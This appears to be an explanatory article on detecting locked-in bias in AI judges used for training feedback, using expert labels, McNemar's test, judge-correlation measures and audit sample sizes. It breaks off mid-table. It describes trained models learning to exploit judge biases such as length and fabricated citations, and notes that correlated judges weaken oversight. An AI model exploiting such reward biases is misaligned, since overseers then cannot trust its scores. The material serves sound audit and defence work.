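# Detecting locked-in bias in AI feedback with expert labels and checkable tasks

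## What AI feedback is and how a judge's bias gets locked in

AI feedback is any label, score, ranking or critique that an AI model produces and that developers use to train or evaluate a model. It grew out of reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method for turning a large language model (LLM) into a chatbot. An LLM is a system that has learned to continue text from enormous amounts of it. Developers show people pairs of the LLM's answers, record which answer each person picks, and adjust the model to write more answers like the ones people picked. Human comparisons are slow and expensive, so in 2022 Yuntao Bai and colleagues had a language model make some of them in a method they named Constitutional AI.

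AI labels work well on average as a substitute for human labels. In *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2024) trained one model on each kind of label to summarise Reddit posts, and human evaluators preferred each model's summaries equally often. The researchers also estimated that AI labels cost less than a tenth as much as human ones.

An average can still hide errors that are consistently in the same direction. The judge is the AI model that gives the feedback, and the trained model is the one that learns from it. If the judge consistently overrates some feature of an answer, the trained model learns to produce that feature. If the trained model or a closely related model then becomes the next judge, the overrating can continue. Auditors of AI feedback look for such errors by comparing the judge's verdicts with verdicts that can be established without it.

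### One round of training

A round of AI feedback starts with a prompt, such as a long Reddit post to summarize, and two candidate answers. The judge receives instructions, sometimes a few worked examples, then the post and both summaries. In Lee and colleagues' setup, the judge outputs a probability for each summary, for instance 0.6 for summary 1 and 0.4 for summary 2. Because the order alone can change the verdict, Lee and colleagues ran each pair again with the summaries reversed and averaged the two results.

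The next step uses a reward model, a separate model that learns to give any answer a single numerical score. Training adjusts it until the gap between its scores for two summaries reproduces the judge's probabilities. Lee and colleagues point out that this amounts to distillation, which means copying one model's behaviour into another. The judge is then no longer needed. The model being trained writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm updates the model to make high-scoring answers more likely.

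Some methods skip the reward model. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) adjusts the model being trained directly on the judge's picks. Lee and colleagues instead had the judge grade each new answer from 1 to 10 during reinforcement learning, and used the grade as the reward. They did this because reward models go stale. A reward model is trained on the old model's answers, and the new answers resemble those less and less as training proceeds. The other way to fix staleness is to repeat the whole round with new answers and new labels.

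When the training is repeated, the newly trained model is an obvious candidate for the next judge. Lee and colleagues came close to this in their experiment on helpful dialogue, where the judge was the same checkpoint (a saved state of a model) that training started from. Human evaluators still preferred the trained model's answers to the starting model's 66% of the time, so a model can learn something useful from its own verdicts. Feuer, Rosenblatt and Elachqar (2026), in *Towards Provably Unbiased LLM Judges via Bias-Bounded Evaluation*, expect AI systems to end up in self-sustaining feedback loops, with LLM judges as one practical source of reward where ground truth is sparse. Developers therefore need a judge most on questions where nobody has an answer key to check it against.

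### Why more labels do not help

A judge's score for an answer has three parts:

$$s = q + b + \varepsilon$$

Here $q$ is the true quality of the answer, $b$ is bias (error that leans in one direction), and $\varepsilon$ is noise (random error in either direction).

Suppose a judge compares a short, accurate answer of quality 7 with a padded one of quality 6, and adds 1.5 points to the padded answer for its length. The short answer is better by 1 point, but the judge scores it 0.5 points lower on average, because 7 − (6 + 1.5) = −0.5. Suppose also that the noise in this gap has a standard deviation of 2 points. Averaging $n$ independent labels reduces that standard deviation to $2/\sqrt{n}$ but leaves the 1.5-point bias unchanged. If the noise follows a bell curve, the chance of ranking the short answer first is as follows.

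| Labels averaged | Spread of the noise | Judge without the length bias | Judge with the length bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 | 69% | 40% |
| 25 | 0.4 | 99% | 11% |
| 100 | 0.2 | over 99.9% | 0.6% |

The biased judge ranks this pair correctly two times in five, so a single label may be right by chance, but the majority of a hundred labels will almost certainly be wrong. Developers rarely label one pair a hundred times, but training a reward model on thousands of different pairs has an equivalent effect. The random errors cancel out, and if the judge gave longer answers a bonus in most of those pairs, the reward model learns to give it too.

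*Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt* (2026) reports both balanced and one-sided errors in a judge that accepted or rejected answers to questions about videos. The judge's prompt included a few worked examples. When a quarter of these were acceptances, the judge wrongly accepted 33 of 200 answers and wrongly rejected 30. Nearly a third of its verdicts were wrong, but the errors nearly cancelled out, so its overall acceptance rate was only 1.5 points from the human rate. When the examples leaned toward acceptance, the errors were one-sided and the judge's acceptance rate rose 20 to 30 points above the human consensus. The judge with balanced errors is usable for estimating how many answers are good, but the lenient judge is not, because grading more answers would not remove its bias.

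### The biases that researchers report most often

Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, gave an early systematic account of judge biases. Four have come up again and again since:

- Position: the verdict depends on which answer comes first. In Zheng and colleagues' 2023 test GPT-4 gave the same verdict after a swap in 65% of cases, and Claude-v1 in 23.8%.
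- Length: longer answers win even if the extra text adds nothing. GPT-3.5 failed to mark down a needlessly repeated list in 91.3% of 23 cases in the same 2023 study.
- Own outputs: a judge scores its own answers above equally good ones from other models. Zheng and colleagues had too little data to settle this in 2023, and Panickssery and colleagues reported it in 2024.
- Confident tone: hedged wording costs an answer marks although its content stays the same, as *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) documented.

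Some of these biases have faded. In *The Judge Can Debias Itself*, Yin, Wu and colleagues (2026) wrote wrong answers in assertive language and right answers in hesitant language, and Claude Opus 4.6 still picked the right one 99.0% of the time. The evidence on position bias is mixed. In *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026) found that LLM judges of 2026 hardly change their verdicts when the order of the answers is swapped, but Opus 4.6 still did so on about one pair in eight in Yin and colleagues' test. The list above can include only biases that someone thought to test for, and it omits a cue that turned out to be worse than any on it, invented academic citations. When the wrong answer carried them, Opus 4.6 was right in 78.8% of cases and the smaller Gemma 4 26B in 51.0%, about the same as guessing.

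### Why the loop does not expose the bias

Every metric a developer can see inside the training loop is based on $s$: the average reward, how often the judge prefers the new model's answers to the old model's, and how well the reward model predicts verdicts it has not seen. None of these metrics separates $q$ from $b$. If the average reward rises by 1 point, quality may have risen by 1 point, or it may have fallen by half a point while longer answers added 1.5 points. The training curve is identical in both cases.

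Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating and Mitigating LLM-as-a-judge Bias in Communication Systems*, showed that bias in judging can harm the trained model. When they fine-tuned an LLM on answers that scored high despite biased features, its performance dropped significantly. The strong judges they tested generally gave biased answers lower scores than clean ones, so the harm comes from the biased answers that still score high. Lee and colleagues noticed that their models wrote longer answers than the baseline after training, whether the labels came from people or from an AI. The models still beat the baseline after a correction for length, but the researchers could make that correction only because they already suspected length and had human evaluations to correct.

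The loop can also make it harder for a model to improve. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) had strong models grade other models on multiple-choice questions, using the judge's own answers in place of the answer key. Each judge underrated the models that were more accurate than itself, because wherever its own answer was wrong, it marked the right one as a mistake. A model trained on such grades loses reward when it answers those questions correctly. A locked-in bias is one that persists through successive rounds of training because nothing inside the loop contradicts it. Finding out how strongly traits persist in practice takes experiments over several rounds.

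Some checks can catch part of a judge's bias without outside labels. Swapping the order of two answers exposes position bias, because everyone agrees that order should not matter. Few other features are so clear-cut. A longer answer, for example, is sometimes the better one. A developer can also have the judge review its own verdicts. Yin and colleagues tested this with three models and seven biases, and accuracy or consistency rose in 20 of the 21 combinations. But on Opus 4.6's weakest test, which used answers with invented citations, self-review corrected only 28 of 106 wrong verdicts, compared with 62 when the prompt warned of the bias beforehand. In the typical failure, the judge correctly identified the citation as fabricated and the claim as false, but still passed its verdict as unbiased. Yin and colleagues could count these corrections only because they already had the right answers.

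### Why a second AI judge helps less than it seems

How much a second judge helps depends on how much bias the two judges share. If two judges each err on 10% of items and their errors are independent, both are wrong together on only 1%. But if part of each judge's bias is common to all judges, averaging over many judges leaves that part unchanged, just as averaging over labels left $b$ unchanged. Averaging shrinks only the parts specific to each judge, provided they point in different directions. Measurements so far suggest that the shared part is large.

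Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, built a measure of it named CAPA (chance adjusted probabilistic agreement):

$$\kappa = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}$$

Here $c_{\text{obs}}$ is how often two models agree, and $c_{\text{exp}}$ is how often two independent models of the same accuracy would agree. Two models that are each right on 90% of yes/no questions would agree on 82% by chance, so if they agree on 91%, $\kappa$ is 0.09/0.18 = 0.5. On questions with more options, CAPA counts two different wrong answers as disagreement, and it uses the models' probabilities where available. Across 130 models, $\kappa$ between models from different developers rose with capability.

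Goel and colleagues then had nine judges mark free-text answers by 39 models as right or wrong, without a key. The marks rose with the similarity between model and judge (average correlation 0.84). Part of this correlation is legitimate, since capable models resemble capable judges, but a correlation of 0.35 to 0.65 remained after the researchers controlled for accuracy. Qwen2.5-72B, for example, marked 71% of the answers from the smaller Qwen2.5-7B as right and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, although Qwen2.5-7B scored 41% on the multiple-choice version of the questions and Llama scored 51%. Choosing a judge from outside the set of models under test therefore does not remove the favouritism. Goel and colleagues acknowledge that these are correlations, and nobody has yet made a model less similar to its judge while holding its ability fixed.

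Kim and colleagues used a simpler measure, how often two models give the same wrong answer when both are wrong. Among 71 models on the HELM leaderboard, the figure was 60%, compared with 33% if models picked randomly among the wrong options. Among 349 models on a HuggingFace leaderboard, it was 42.3%, compared with 12.7% for random picks. The errors of more accurate models overlapped more, even across companies and architectures. Random picking is an easy baseline to exceed, because some wrong options are more tempting than others. Whatever the cause of the overlap, a second judge that picks the same wrong answer as the first will confirm the error.

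Judges built differently can still make the same mistakes. In September and October 2026, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, compared decision models, which return a probability for each permitted answer and write no text, with ordinary LLM judges, which reason before they answer. Their main decision model was Jev, from the company TypeSafe. From each of seven sets of human-rated items, they took the 12 wrong answers to which Jev had assigned the highest confidence, 84 in total. Three LLM judges gave 252 verdicts on these items, and 242 of them (96.0%) repeated Jev's wrong answer. Independent errors would have produced 50.3%, a baseline that already allows for shared habits such as marking everything a little low. For another decision model, Perplexity's Decider, the LLM judges repeated 86.5% of the wrong answers, compared with 47.9% expected from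 independent errors.

Some of those errors may be the raters' own. In the sets with several raters per item, 62 of Jev's 72 confident errors were on items the raters had disagreed about. Lukassen and colleagues found a similar result. They added irrelevant cues, such as an angry tone or a fake citation, and the same prompts misled both kinds of judge.

A standard formula converts such overlap into a number of independent judges. With $n$ judges whose errors have an average correlation $\rho$, the panel carries the information of

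$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured $\rho = 0.56$ for GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, so these three judges from three companies count as about 1.4. They made the same error together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, found that nine judges from seven model families were worth 2.18 votes, and at that level of correlation no number of further judges would lift the total above about 2.6. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, where independence predicts fewer than one. The task was to say whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and about half of these unanimous errors were a wrong "contradiction". So part of what the nine judges shared was bias in the strict sense, an error with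 a direction.

Mixing strong and weak judges helps somewhat. Hossain and colleagues measured an average error correlation of only 0.07 between frontier models and small open-weight ones, and adding five small judges to six frontier judges raised the effective number of judges from 1.88 to 3.83. But the mixed panel's majority vote was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for the three frontier judges from different companies. To learn whether a particular second judge errs in different places from the first, a developer has to find out where each one errs, which can't be determined from their agreement.

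An anchor, which is an item whose right verdict is known independently of the judge, can settle the question. A gold-labelled item has a verdict, called the gold label, from a source more trustworthy than the judge. That source is usually a qualified expert, who can still be wrong. A checkable task has an answer that a test, a proof checker or an answer key can verify. A planted error is a mistake that an auditor inserts into a piece of work to see whether the judge reports it.

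## Comparing AI feedback with labels from experts

The most direct way to find a judge's errors is to have qualified people answer the same questions without seeing the judge's verdicts, and then compare the answers. The items they answer form the audit sample. A badly run comparison can easily make a biased judge look unbiased, so most of the work goes into the steps before it.

### How to run the audit

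An auditor starts by writing down the exact question that the label answers. "Which answer is better?" is too vague, because the expert may care most about accuracy and the AI judge about completeness, so a disagreement may not be an error. In *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (Philipp, Fassbender and colleagues, 2026), ten physicians marked LLM answers to questions from German medical flashcards. An answer counted as correct if it was medically accurate, complete enough and free of false statements, whatever its wording. Physicians could abstain if they lacked the expertise to decide.

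Expert labels for one criterion test an AI judge only on that criterion, and a judge that does well on it can do badly on another. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites a comparison of five LLM judges with clinicians in which even the best judge reproduced the human ratings on only some of eleven criteria. A judge that matches experts on completeness therefore still needs a separate check on safety.

The items should be drawn at random from the judge's real workload. If the auditor picks more of one kind, the results need reweighting. *Adapt or Calibrate?* (2026), for example, checked a judge of answers about medical images on 200 free-form answers, half of which the judge had accepted and half rejected. An even split helps measure both wrong acceptances and wrong rejections, but the 96.5% agreement applies to the ordinary workload only if the judge also accepts about half the answers there, or errs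 equally often on accepted and rejected answers.

The experts should not know the judge's verdict or who wrote each answer. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) found that crowdworkers who saw an LLM's suggested labels chose labels closer to those suggestions, and left open whether domain experts would be less influenced. An expert who recognises the author of an answer may also let the author's reputation affect the grade.

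Each item needs labels from at least two experts who work independently. With only one label, nobody can tell whether a disagreement is the judge's error or the expert's. In *Adapt or Calibrate?*, a single author, who was not a clinician, labelled all 200 answers. Philipp and colleagues used ten physicians, and assigned two to each of 3,600 questions and all ten to a further 200, in random order and with no discussion between them.

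Some of those labels will conflict, so the auditor needs a rule for resolving disagreements. Philipp and colleagues used the majority label among the physicians who had not abstained and, where there was no majority, asked the tenth physician. This settled 2,537 of 2,770 open cases. The researchers left out of the comparison the 374 of 19,000 answers that still had no majority. The auditor should fix the rule before looking at the judge's verdicts, because the choice of rule can change the result a great deal. The review *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) describes a judge that agreed with at least one expert on 83% of items but with the majority of experts on only 51%.

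Philipp and colleagues measured agreement with Cohen's κ, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. The best of their nine judges, Gemini 3 Flash, reached 0.694 against the physicians' consensus. For reference, they also compared each physician with the majority of the other nine physicians, and got an average of 0.709. By this measure, the judge was nearly as good as a physician.

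### What an agreement rate hides

Unfortunately, neither agreement nor κ can show whether the errors lean in one direction. Suppose experts and a judge each pick the better answer in 200 pairs, and every pair has a longer and a shorter answer. The experts pick the longer one in 100 pairs. Here are two ways the audit could come out:

| | Audit A | Audit B |
|---|---|---|
| Judge picks the longer answer, experts the shorter | 20 | 30 |
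| Judge picks the shorter answer, experts the longer | 20 | 10 |
| Agreement | 80% | 80% |
| Cohen's κ | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Pairs in which the judge picks the longer answer | 100 | 120 |
| McNemar's z | 0 | 3.16 |

The judge in Audit A makes plenty of mistakes, but they don't favour either length. The judge in Audit B has a length bias. McNemar's test, a standard test for paired yes/no data, tells the two apart. It ignores the 160 pairs on which everyone agrees and asks whether the 40 disagreements could be coin flips:

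$$z = \frac{n_{\text{long}} - n_{\text{short}}}{\sqrt{n_{\text{long}} + n_{\text{short}}}} = \frac{30 - 10}{\sqrt{40}} \approx 3.2$$

Here $n_{\text{long}}$ counts the disagreements in which the judge chose the longer answer, and $n_{\text{short}}$ counts the rest. If the 40 disagreements were coin flips, the difference between the two counts would have a standard deviation of $\sqrt{40}$, about 6.3, so a difference of 20 is 3.2 standard deviations from zero. Chance alone would produce a split at least this uneven, in either direction, in about one of every 450 audits. The judge picks the longer answer 10 percentage points more often than the experts do, with a 95% interval of roughly 4 to 16 points. Detecting a much smaller lean would require a larger sample.

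However, this test can indicate a length bias when there is none. Suppose the experts prefer the longer answer in 140 of the 200 pairs, and the judge has no length bias but gets a random fifth of the pairs wrong. It will then miss 28 of the 140 and 12 of the 60, and the test gives z = −2.5, as if the judge favored short answers. It is safer to compare the error rates as well. Here both are 20% (28/140 and 12/60), so there is no length bias. In Audit B, by contrast, the judge errs on 30% of the pairs where the experts chose the shorter answer and on 10% of those where they chose the longer.

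An LLM judge can agree closely with experts and still score too high or too low on average. *Scaling Clinical Judgment to Evaluate Medical AI* (Buckley, Kanjee and colleagues, 2026) compared LLM judges with physicians' scores for answers to medical cases. For scores, the counterpart of McNemar's comparison is the average gap between judge and experts on the same answers. On emergency-department cases, Claude Opus 4.6 agreed with physicians 91% of the time, more than the 88% agreement among physicians, but its average score was 82% and theirs was 78%. On diagnostic puzzles from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, it was harsher than physicians by a much wider margin, averaging 71% to their 88%. Pooling the two tasks would let the leniency on one partly offset the harshness on the other.

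The comparison also has to be with experts rather than with other models. Philipp and colleagues found that four of five models rated their own answers 8 to 16 percentage points more favourably than judges from other model families did. However, a judge that is lenient with all answers would also produce such a gap, and the researchers measured the gap against other LLMs even though they had physicians' labels for the same answers. Buckley and colleagues looked for this favouritism in three stronger judges on four tasks and found no systematic sign of it.

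### Choosing which features to test

McNemar's test can detect a length bias only if someone sorts the disagreements by length. The obvious features to start with are those that have misled judges before and those that a trained model can easily change, such as headings or tone. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) tested reward models and LLM judges on several of these, including jargon and vagueness, and reported an 89.5% preference for structured answers and a 60.1% preference for verbose ones. Those rates alone are not evidence of bias, since experts may like structure too, so the bias is the part that remains after subtracting the experts' own preference.

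Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Constitutional AI*, developed a way to search for biases that nobody has thought to test for. In Constitutional AI, people write down principles and a model applies them to produce labels. Inverse Constitutional AI starts from the labels and works back to principles that would reproduce them:

1. An LLM sees one pair of answers at a time, along with the recorded choice, and proposes principles that would explain it, such as "select the more polite output".
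2. A clustering algorithm groups principles that mean nearly the same thing.
3. The method keeps one principle from each group.
4. An LLM applies each remaining principle to the whole dataset, and the method counts how often the principle picks the recorded winner, picks the loser, or does not apply.
5. The method discards principles that rarely apply or do not help, and ranks the others.

To look for biases, Findeis and colleagues generated 400 candidate principles from 1,000 human choices, picked out the suspicious ones by hand, and tested those on about 13,000 choices from three datasets. Selecting an "overly lengthy" answer matched 57.1% of the relevant choices in Chatbot Arena and 57.7% in PRISM, both collections of human votes on chatbot answers. Preferring numbered lists matched 73.4% in the third dataset, AlpacaEval, but applied to only about one pair in eight. Putting neutrality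 ahead of information matched 58.0% in PRISM and 40.8% in Chatbot Arena, so the two groups of people leaned in opposite directions.

An auditor can run the same search on a judge's choices and the experts' choices for the same pairs, and treat any principle that fits the judge's choices much better than the experts' as a possible bias. *Evaluation techniques for frontier artificial intelligence* (Findeis, 2026) builds on the method with a toolkit that compares which traits expert, non-expert and AI annotators reward.

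Findeis and colleagues state that a principle that matches the labels need not be the reason for them, and that several different sets of principles may fit equally well. An LLM both proposes and applies the principles, so the method may miss a feature that LLMs in general overlook. This gap matters more for auditing AI than for auditing people.

In *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis*, Wedgwood, Yadav and Smith (2026) rely less on an LLM's guesses. They turn each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and train a small neural network called a sparse autoencoder to break the difference between two answers into a few recurring features. An LLM only names the features afterwards, and a second LLM checks the names on new examples. In 27,734 pairs, 18 of the 32 features passed that check. One of them, which few auditors would have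 thought to test for, was a focus on concrete structures and measurable processes over flexibility and uncertainty. GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash all favoured it, while the human raters tended to disfavour it.

Their results also show why the final test needs experts. On questions from Reddit about law and academia, GPT-5.1 agreed with Reddit users only about 30% of the time, well below the 50% expected by chance. In the legal threads, it favoured answers that clarified facts or formal procedures over ones that suggested surveillance equipment or lawsuits. These preferences differ strongly from those of Reddit users, but a lawyer might well agree with GPT-5.1.

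An auditor who tests 20 features at the usual 5% level should expect one false alarm even if the judge has no bias. The simplest correction (Bonferroni's) divides the 5% by the number of tests. With 20 features the threshold becomes 0.25%, so the 30–10 split above, with a p-value of 0.22%, barely passes, and it would fail with 32 features. A better approach is to search for biased features in one part of the data and then test the two or three best candidates on expert labels not used in the search.

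### An audit with business experts

Arnal, Denfir and colleagues (2026), from the company Sovrano AI, ran one of the most expensive recent comparisons in *EuroExec*. They recruited 47 people with professional experience in finance, marketing, business or product management in Europe. These experts wrote 413 tasks based on cases they had worked on, each with a checklist of 5 to 10 things a good answer should do. Six LLMs answered every task. Two experts in the relevant field then graded each answer independently, with the model names removed and the order shuffled. They scored five qualities from 1 to 5 (the rubric), marked the checklist and ranked the six answers. The answers averaged about 7,500 words, and the grading took more than 4,000 hours.

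DeepSeek v4-Pro, which was not among the six models, then did the same grading as an AI judge.

| Model | Rubric: experts | Rubric: judge | Checklist: experts | Checklist: judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 4.14 | 4.54 | 61.9% | 61.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 3.91 | 4.11 | 58.4% | 51.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 3.78 | 3.86 | 51.5% | 47.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3.64 | 3.45 | 47.5% | 39.9% |
| GLM-5.2 | 3.41 | 3.22 | 42.9% | 34.5% |
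| Mistral Large | 3.04 | 2.72 | 37.8% | 27.2% |

The judge did very well on the usual measures, which compare rankings but not the size of the gaps between scores. It put the six models in the same order as the experts. On single tasks, its rankings correlated better with an individual expert's (Kendall's τ of 0.47 to 0.51, where 1 means the same order) than two experts' rankings correlated with each other (0.34 to 0.43). But its rubric scores were too high for the three best models and too low for the other three, so the gap between first and last was 1.82 points, compared with 1.10 in the experts' scores.

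The judge overrated the best models and underrated the worst, as Arnal and colleagues conclude, but only on the rubric. On the checklist, it scored every model lower than the experts did, by 0.9 points for Fable 5 and 10.6 for Mistral Large. For the same answers, it rated GPT-5.5 higher than the experts did on the rubric and lower on the checklist.

A model trained on the rubric scores would get too much reward for whatever separates Fable 5's answers from Mistral Large's. It isn't clear what that is, because the comparison groups answers by model and not by features such as length or polish. Part of the stretch may also come from the experts, if they avoided the ends of the scale. The tasks are not a random sample of business questions, because the experts had to rewrite each one, about 30 times on average, until an LLM met no more than 60% of its checklist. Arnal and colleagues tested only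 one judge, so the pattern may be specific to DeepSeek.

### When the gold labels are wrong

Experts have biases too, so an audit estimates $b - b_e$, where $b$ is the judge's bias and $b_e$ is the experts'. Random errors by the experts mostly add noise to this estimate, but a bias they share with the judge cancels out. If the experts and the judge both overrate long answers by 1.5 points, the audit will show no length bias.

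The best-known evidence that this can happen comes from an earlier generation of models. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2024), in *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*, had one group of crowdworkers give LLM answers an overall score and another group mark specific errors in the same answers. Refusing to answer lowered the overall score most, and factual errors lowered it much less. Hosking and colleagues then told the models to write assertively or hesitantly, and carefully checked a subset of the answers themselves. Crowdworkers missed factual errors in general, and missed more in assertive answers, even though the form asked about factual errors directly. The crowdworkers were not subject experts, but an expert in a hurry may also rely on tone instead of checking, so an audit of factual accuracy should pay experts for the time it takes to look things up.

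Benchmarks built from preference labels can contain such biases too. *UNMASK* (2026) ran an automatic search for shortcuts on RewardBench 2, a benchmark of human preferences, and found that markdown headings predicted the preferred answer in the factuality section. Length predicted it in a section meant to be neutral. A judge that favors headings would score well on the factuality section partly because of that bias. Labels can also be wrong, as *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight* (2025) found when it recomputed the answers in a test of medical calculations.

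Experts also disagree with each other in good faith. In Philipp and colleagues' study, two physicians gave the same label 84.1% of the time on average. *OpenMTB-Audit* (2026) had two oncologists review the same 50 cases from a cancer-treatment benchmark. One matched the benchmark's labels on all 50 and the other on 34. The differences followed a pattern, possibly because the first applied the written definitions strictly while the second went by preferred clinical practice. When experts differ systematically like this, the choice of oncologist could determine which way a judge appears to be biased.

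Experts disagree less when the question is narrower. In EuroExec, two experts' checklist results for the same answer correlated at 0.52, but their rubric scores correlated at only 0.29. Comparing the judge with each expert, as well as with the consensus, also helps. If the judge favours longer answers more than every expert does, the finding doesn't depend on which experts the auditor hired.

In *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) suggest that the condition raters are in while they work is a less obvious source of shared error. Stressful conditions that push many raters in the same direction for weeks would add bias to the labels, not just noise. This is a hypothesis with a plan for testing it, and most of the public evidence about strain on annotators comes from content moderation, where the work is different. Researchers can still take precautions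 with little effort by randomising the order of the items, recording when each label was made, and comparing early labels with late ones.

The most serious threat to an audit is that experts may get their labels from an AI. Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West (2023), in *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, estimated that 33–46% of crowdworkers used an LLM for a summarising task. *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work* (2023) put the figure at around 30%, and found that asking workers not to use an LLM and making it harder to do so, for example by disabling copy and paste, cut use by about half. Both studies looked at crowdworkers writing text, but better-paid raters use AI too. International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI Contractors Fired for Using AI on ChatGPT Training Work* relays a 404 Media report that contractors rating ChatGPT's answers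 lost their work for using AI. The contractors' reviewers have instructions not to rely on AI detectors, because the detectors are unreliable.

Such help makes the judge look better than it is. In Audit B, suppose the experts had consulted an assistant with the same habits as the judge and switched to the judge's answer on half of the 40 disagreements, in equal proportion on both sides. The split would then be 15 to 5. Agreement would rise from 80% to 90% and z would fall from 3.2 to 2.2, even though the judge would be exactly as biased as before. The lean would no longer be significant after correcting for even two features. Because models from different companies share so many errors, it hardly matters whether the assistant and the judge are the same model.

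This can happen even with conscientious experts. HuffPost Greece's *«Αιμομιξία» στην Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη*, which relays interviews from *New Scientist*, describes a paid AI trainer who began by using an LLM only to check her own work for mistakes. For an audit, that is about the worst way to use one, because the answers she would change are those where she and the model disagree. A rule against AI help therefore has to cover checking as well as drafting. With a small panel, the auditor can enforce it by having the experts work in supervised sessions.

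## How large a spot-check audit must be

Supervised sessions make expert labels even more expensive, so an auditor wants the smallest sample that will do. How small it can be depends on how rare the error is, what the auditor wants to learn about it, and whether it occurs throughout the judge's work or mainly in one part of it.

### The chance of seeing a rare error

Suppose a judge makes a certain error on a fraction $r$ of its items, for example by accepting an answer with an invented citation. An item drawn at random is free of the error with probability $1-r$. Two independent draws are both free of it with probability $(1-r)^2$, and $n$ draws with probability $(1-r)^n$. The chance that the sample contains at least one case is therefore

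$$P(\text{at least one case}) = 1-(1-r)^n$$

An error that occurs on 1% of items turns up once in 100 checks on average, but 37% of samples of 100 contain no case. To have a 95% chance of seeing an error that occurs at rate $r$, the auditor needs to check $n \ge \ln(0.05)/\ln(1-r)$ items, which is 299 when $r$ is 1%.

| How often the error occurs | Chance of a case in 100 checks | Checks for a 95% chance |
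|---|---|---|
| 10% | over 99.9% | 29 |
| 5% | 99.4% | 59 |
| 1% | 63% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 9.5% | 2,995 |

The formula assumes independent draws. Ten answers to the same prompt may all contain the error or all lack it, so checking them can give much less information than ten independent checks.

Researchers can easily run too few trials without noticing. *Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure* (2026) describes an experiment in which tools failed at random while language models were using them, at rates as low as 1 in 10,000. Each setting had only 50 trials at the rarer rates. No tool failed in any of the 90 settings with the three lowest rates, so the experiment couldn't show how models react to failures that rare. The formula predicts no failures in about 88 of those 90 settings.

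One case is not enough to show a bias, since any judge makes occasional random mistakes. An auditor needs about 630 checks to have a 95% chance of seeing at least three cases of an error that occurs in 1% of judgments.

### What a clean audit rules out

If $n$ checks find no errors, the observed rate is zero, and the usual formula for a confidence interval gives an interval from zero to zero. That claims far too much. A better approach is to ask how high the true rate could be before a clean sample became implausible. Taking 5% as the limit of plausibility:

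$$(1-r)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad n\ln(1-r) = \ln(0.05) \approx -3$$

For small $r$, $\ln(1-r)$ is approximately $-r$, so

$$r \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

Statisticians call this the rule of three. A hundred clean checks give an upper limit of 3% (the exact figure is 2.95%), and 300 give 1%. If the true rate were above the limit, a clean sample would occur less than 5% of the time. At other confidence levels, only the numerator changes. *SignalCount* (2026), a paper on estimating how many documents in a collection meet a description, uses the 90% level, where the limit is 2.3/$n$. At 99% it is 4.6/$n$.

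*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) applies this arithmetic to safety tests, where clean results are common and people tend to infer a lot from them. A model that produces harmful output on one prompt in 1,000 has a 73% chance of producing none on the 313 prompts of the StrongREJECT test. A clean run on 520 prompts puts an upper limit of 0.57% on the rate of harmful output, and a clean run on 2,100 prompts, the largest test suite in the paper's review, lowers that limit to 0.14%.

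Requiring an audit with no errors can also reject a good judge. Suppose a developer wants an error rate below 1% and requires 299 checks without an error. *Practical Boundary Degeneracy and Reverse-Martingale Limits in Sequential Binary Models* (2026) calculates that a process with a true error rate of 0.5% passes such a test only 22% of the time, so a judge with half the maximum error rate would usually fail. Allowing a few errors in a larger sample separates good judges from bad ones better.

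The rule of three came into wide use in medicine, where a small trial may report no side effects. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for people who review drug trials, recommends the rule but also advises reviewers to check how thoroughly investigators looked for side effects. An audit likewise depends on how many of the judge's errors the experts notice. If they notice only 70%, the upper limit on the error rate rises from 3/$n$ to 3/(0.7$n$), or about 4.3/$n$, and the number of checks needed rises from 299 to 427. If they share the judge's bias and notice none of its errors, even a large audit that finds no errors can't put an upper limit on the error rate.

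### Measuring a rate or a lean

An auditor who already knows that the judge makes an error will want to know how often. For an error rate near $p$, the number of checks that gives a 95% interval of plus or minus $m$ is

$$n = \frac{1.96^2\,p(1-p)}{m^2}$$

Measuring a rate near 10% to within 3 points takes 385 checks. Measuring it to within 1 point takes 3,458, because tripling the precision requires nine times as many checks.

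Showing that errors lean in one direction is a separate problem, because McNemar's test uses only the disagreements between judge and experts. Let $s$ be the share of disagreements that go the more common way, which was 75% in Audit B. For an 80% chance that the test detects the lean at the 5% level, the number of disagreements has to be about

$$D = \left(\frac{1.96 + 0.84 \cdot 2\sqrt{s(1-s)}}{2s-1}\right)^2$$

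The 1.96 comes from the 5% level and the 0.84 from the 80% chance. A 75–25 split needs 29 disagreements, and a 60–40 split needs 194. Dividing by the disagreement rate turns these into numbers of items:

| What the auditor wants | Example | Items needed |
|---|---|---|
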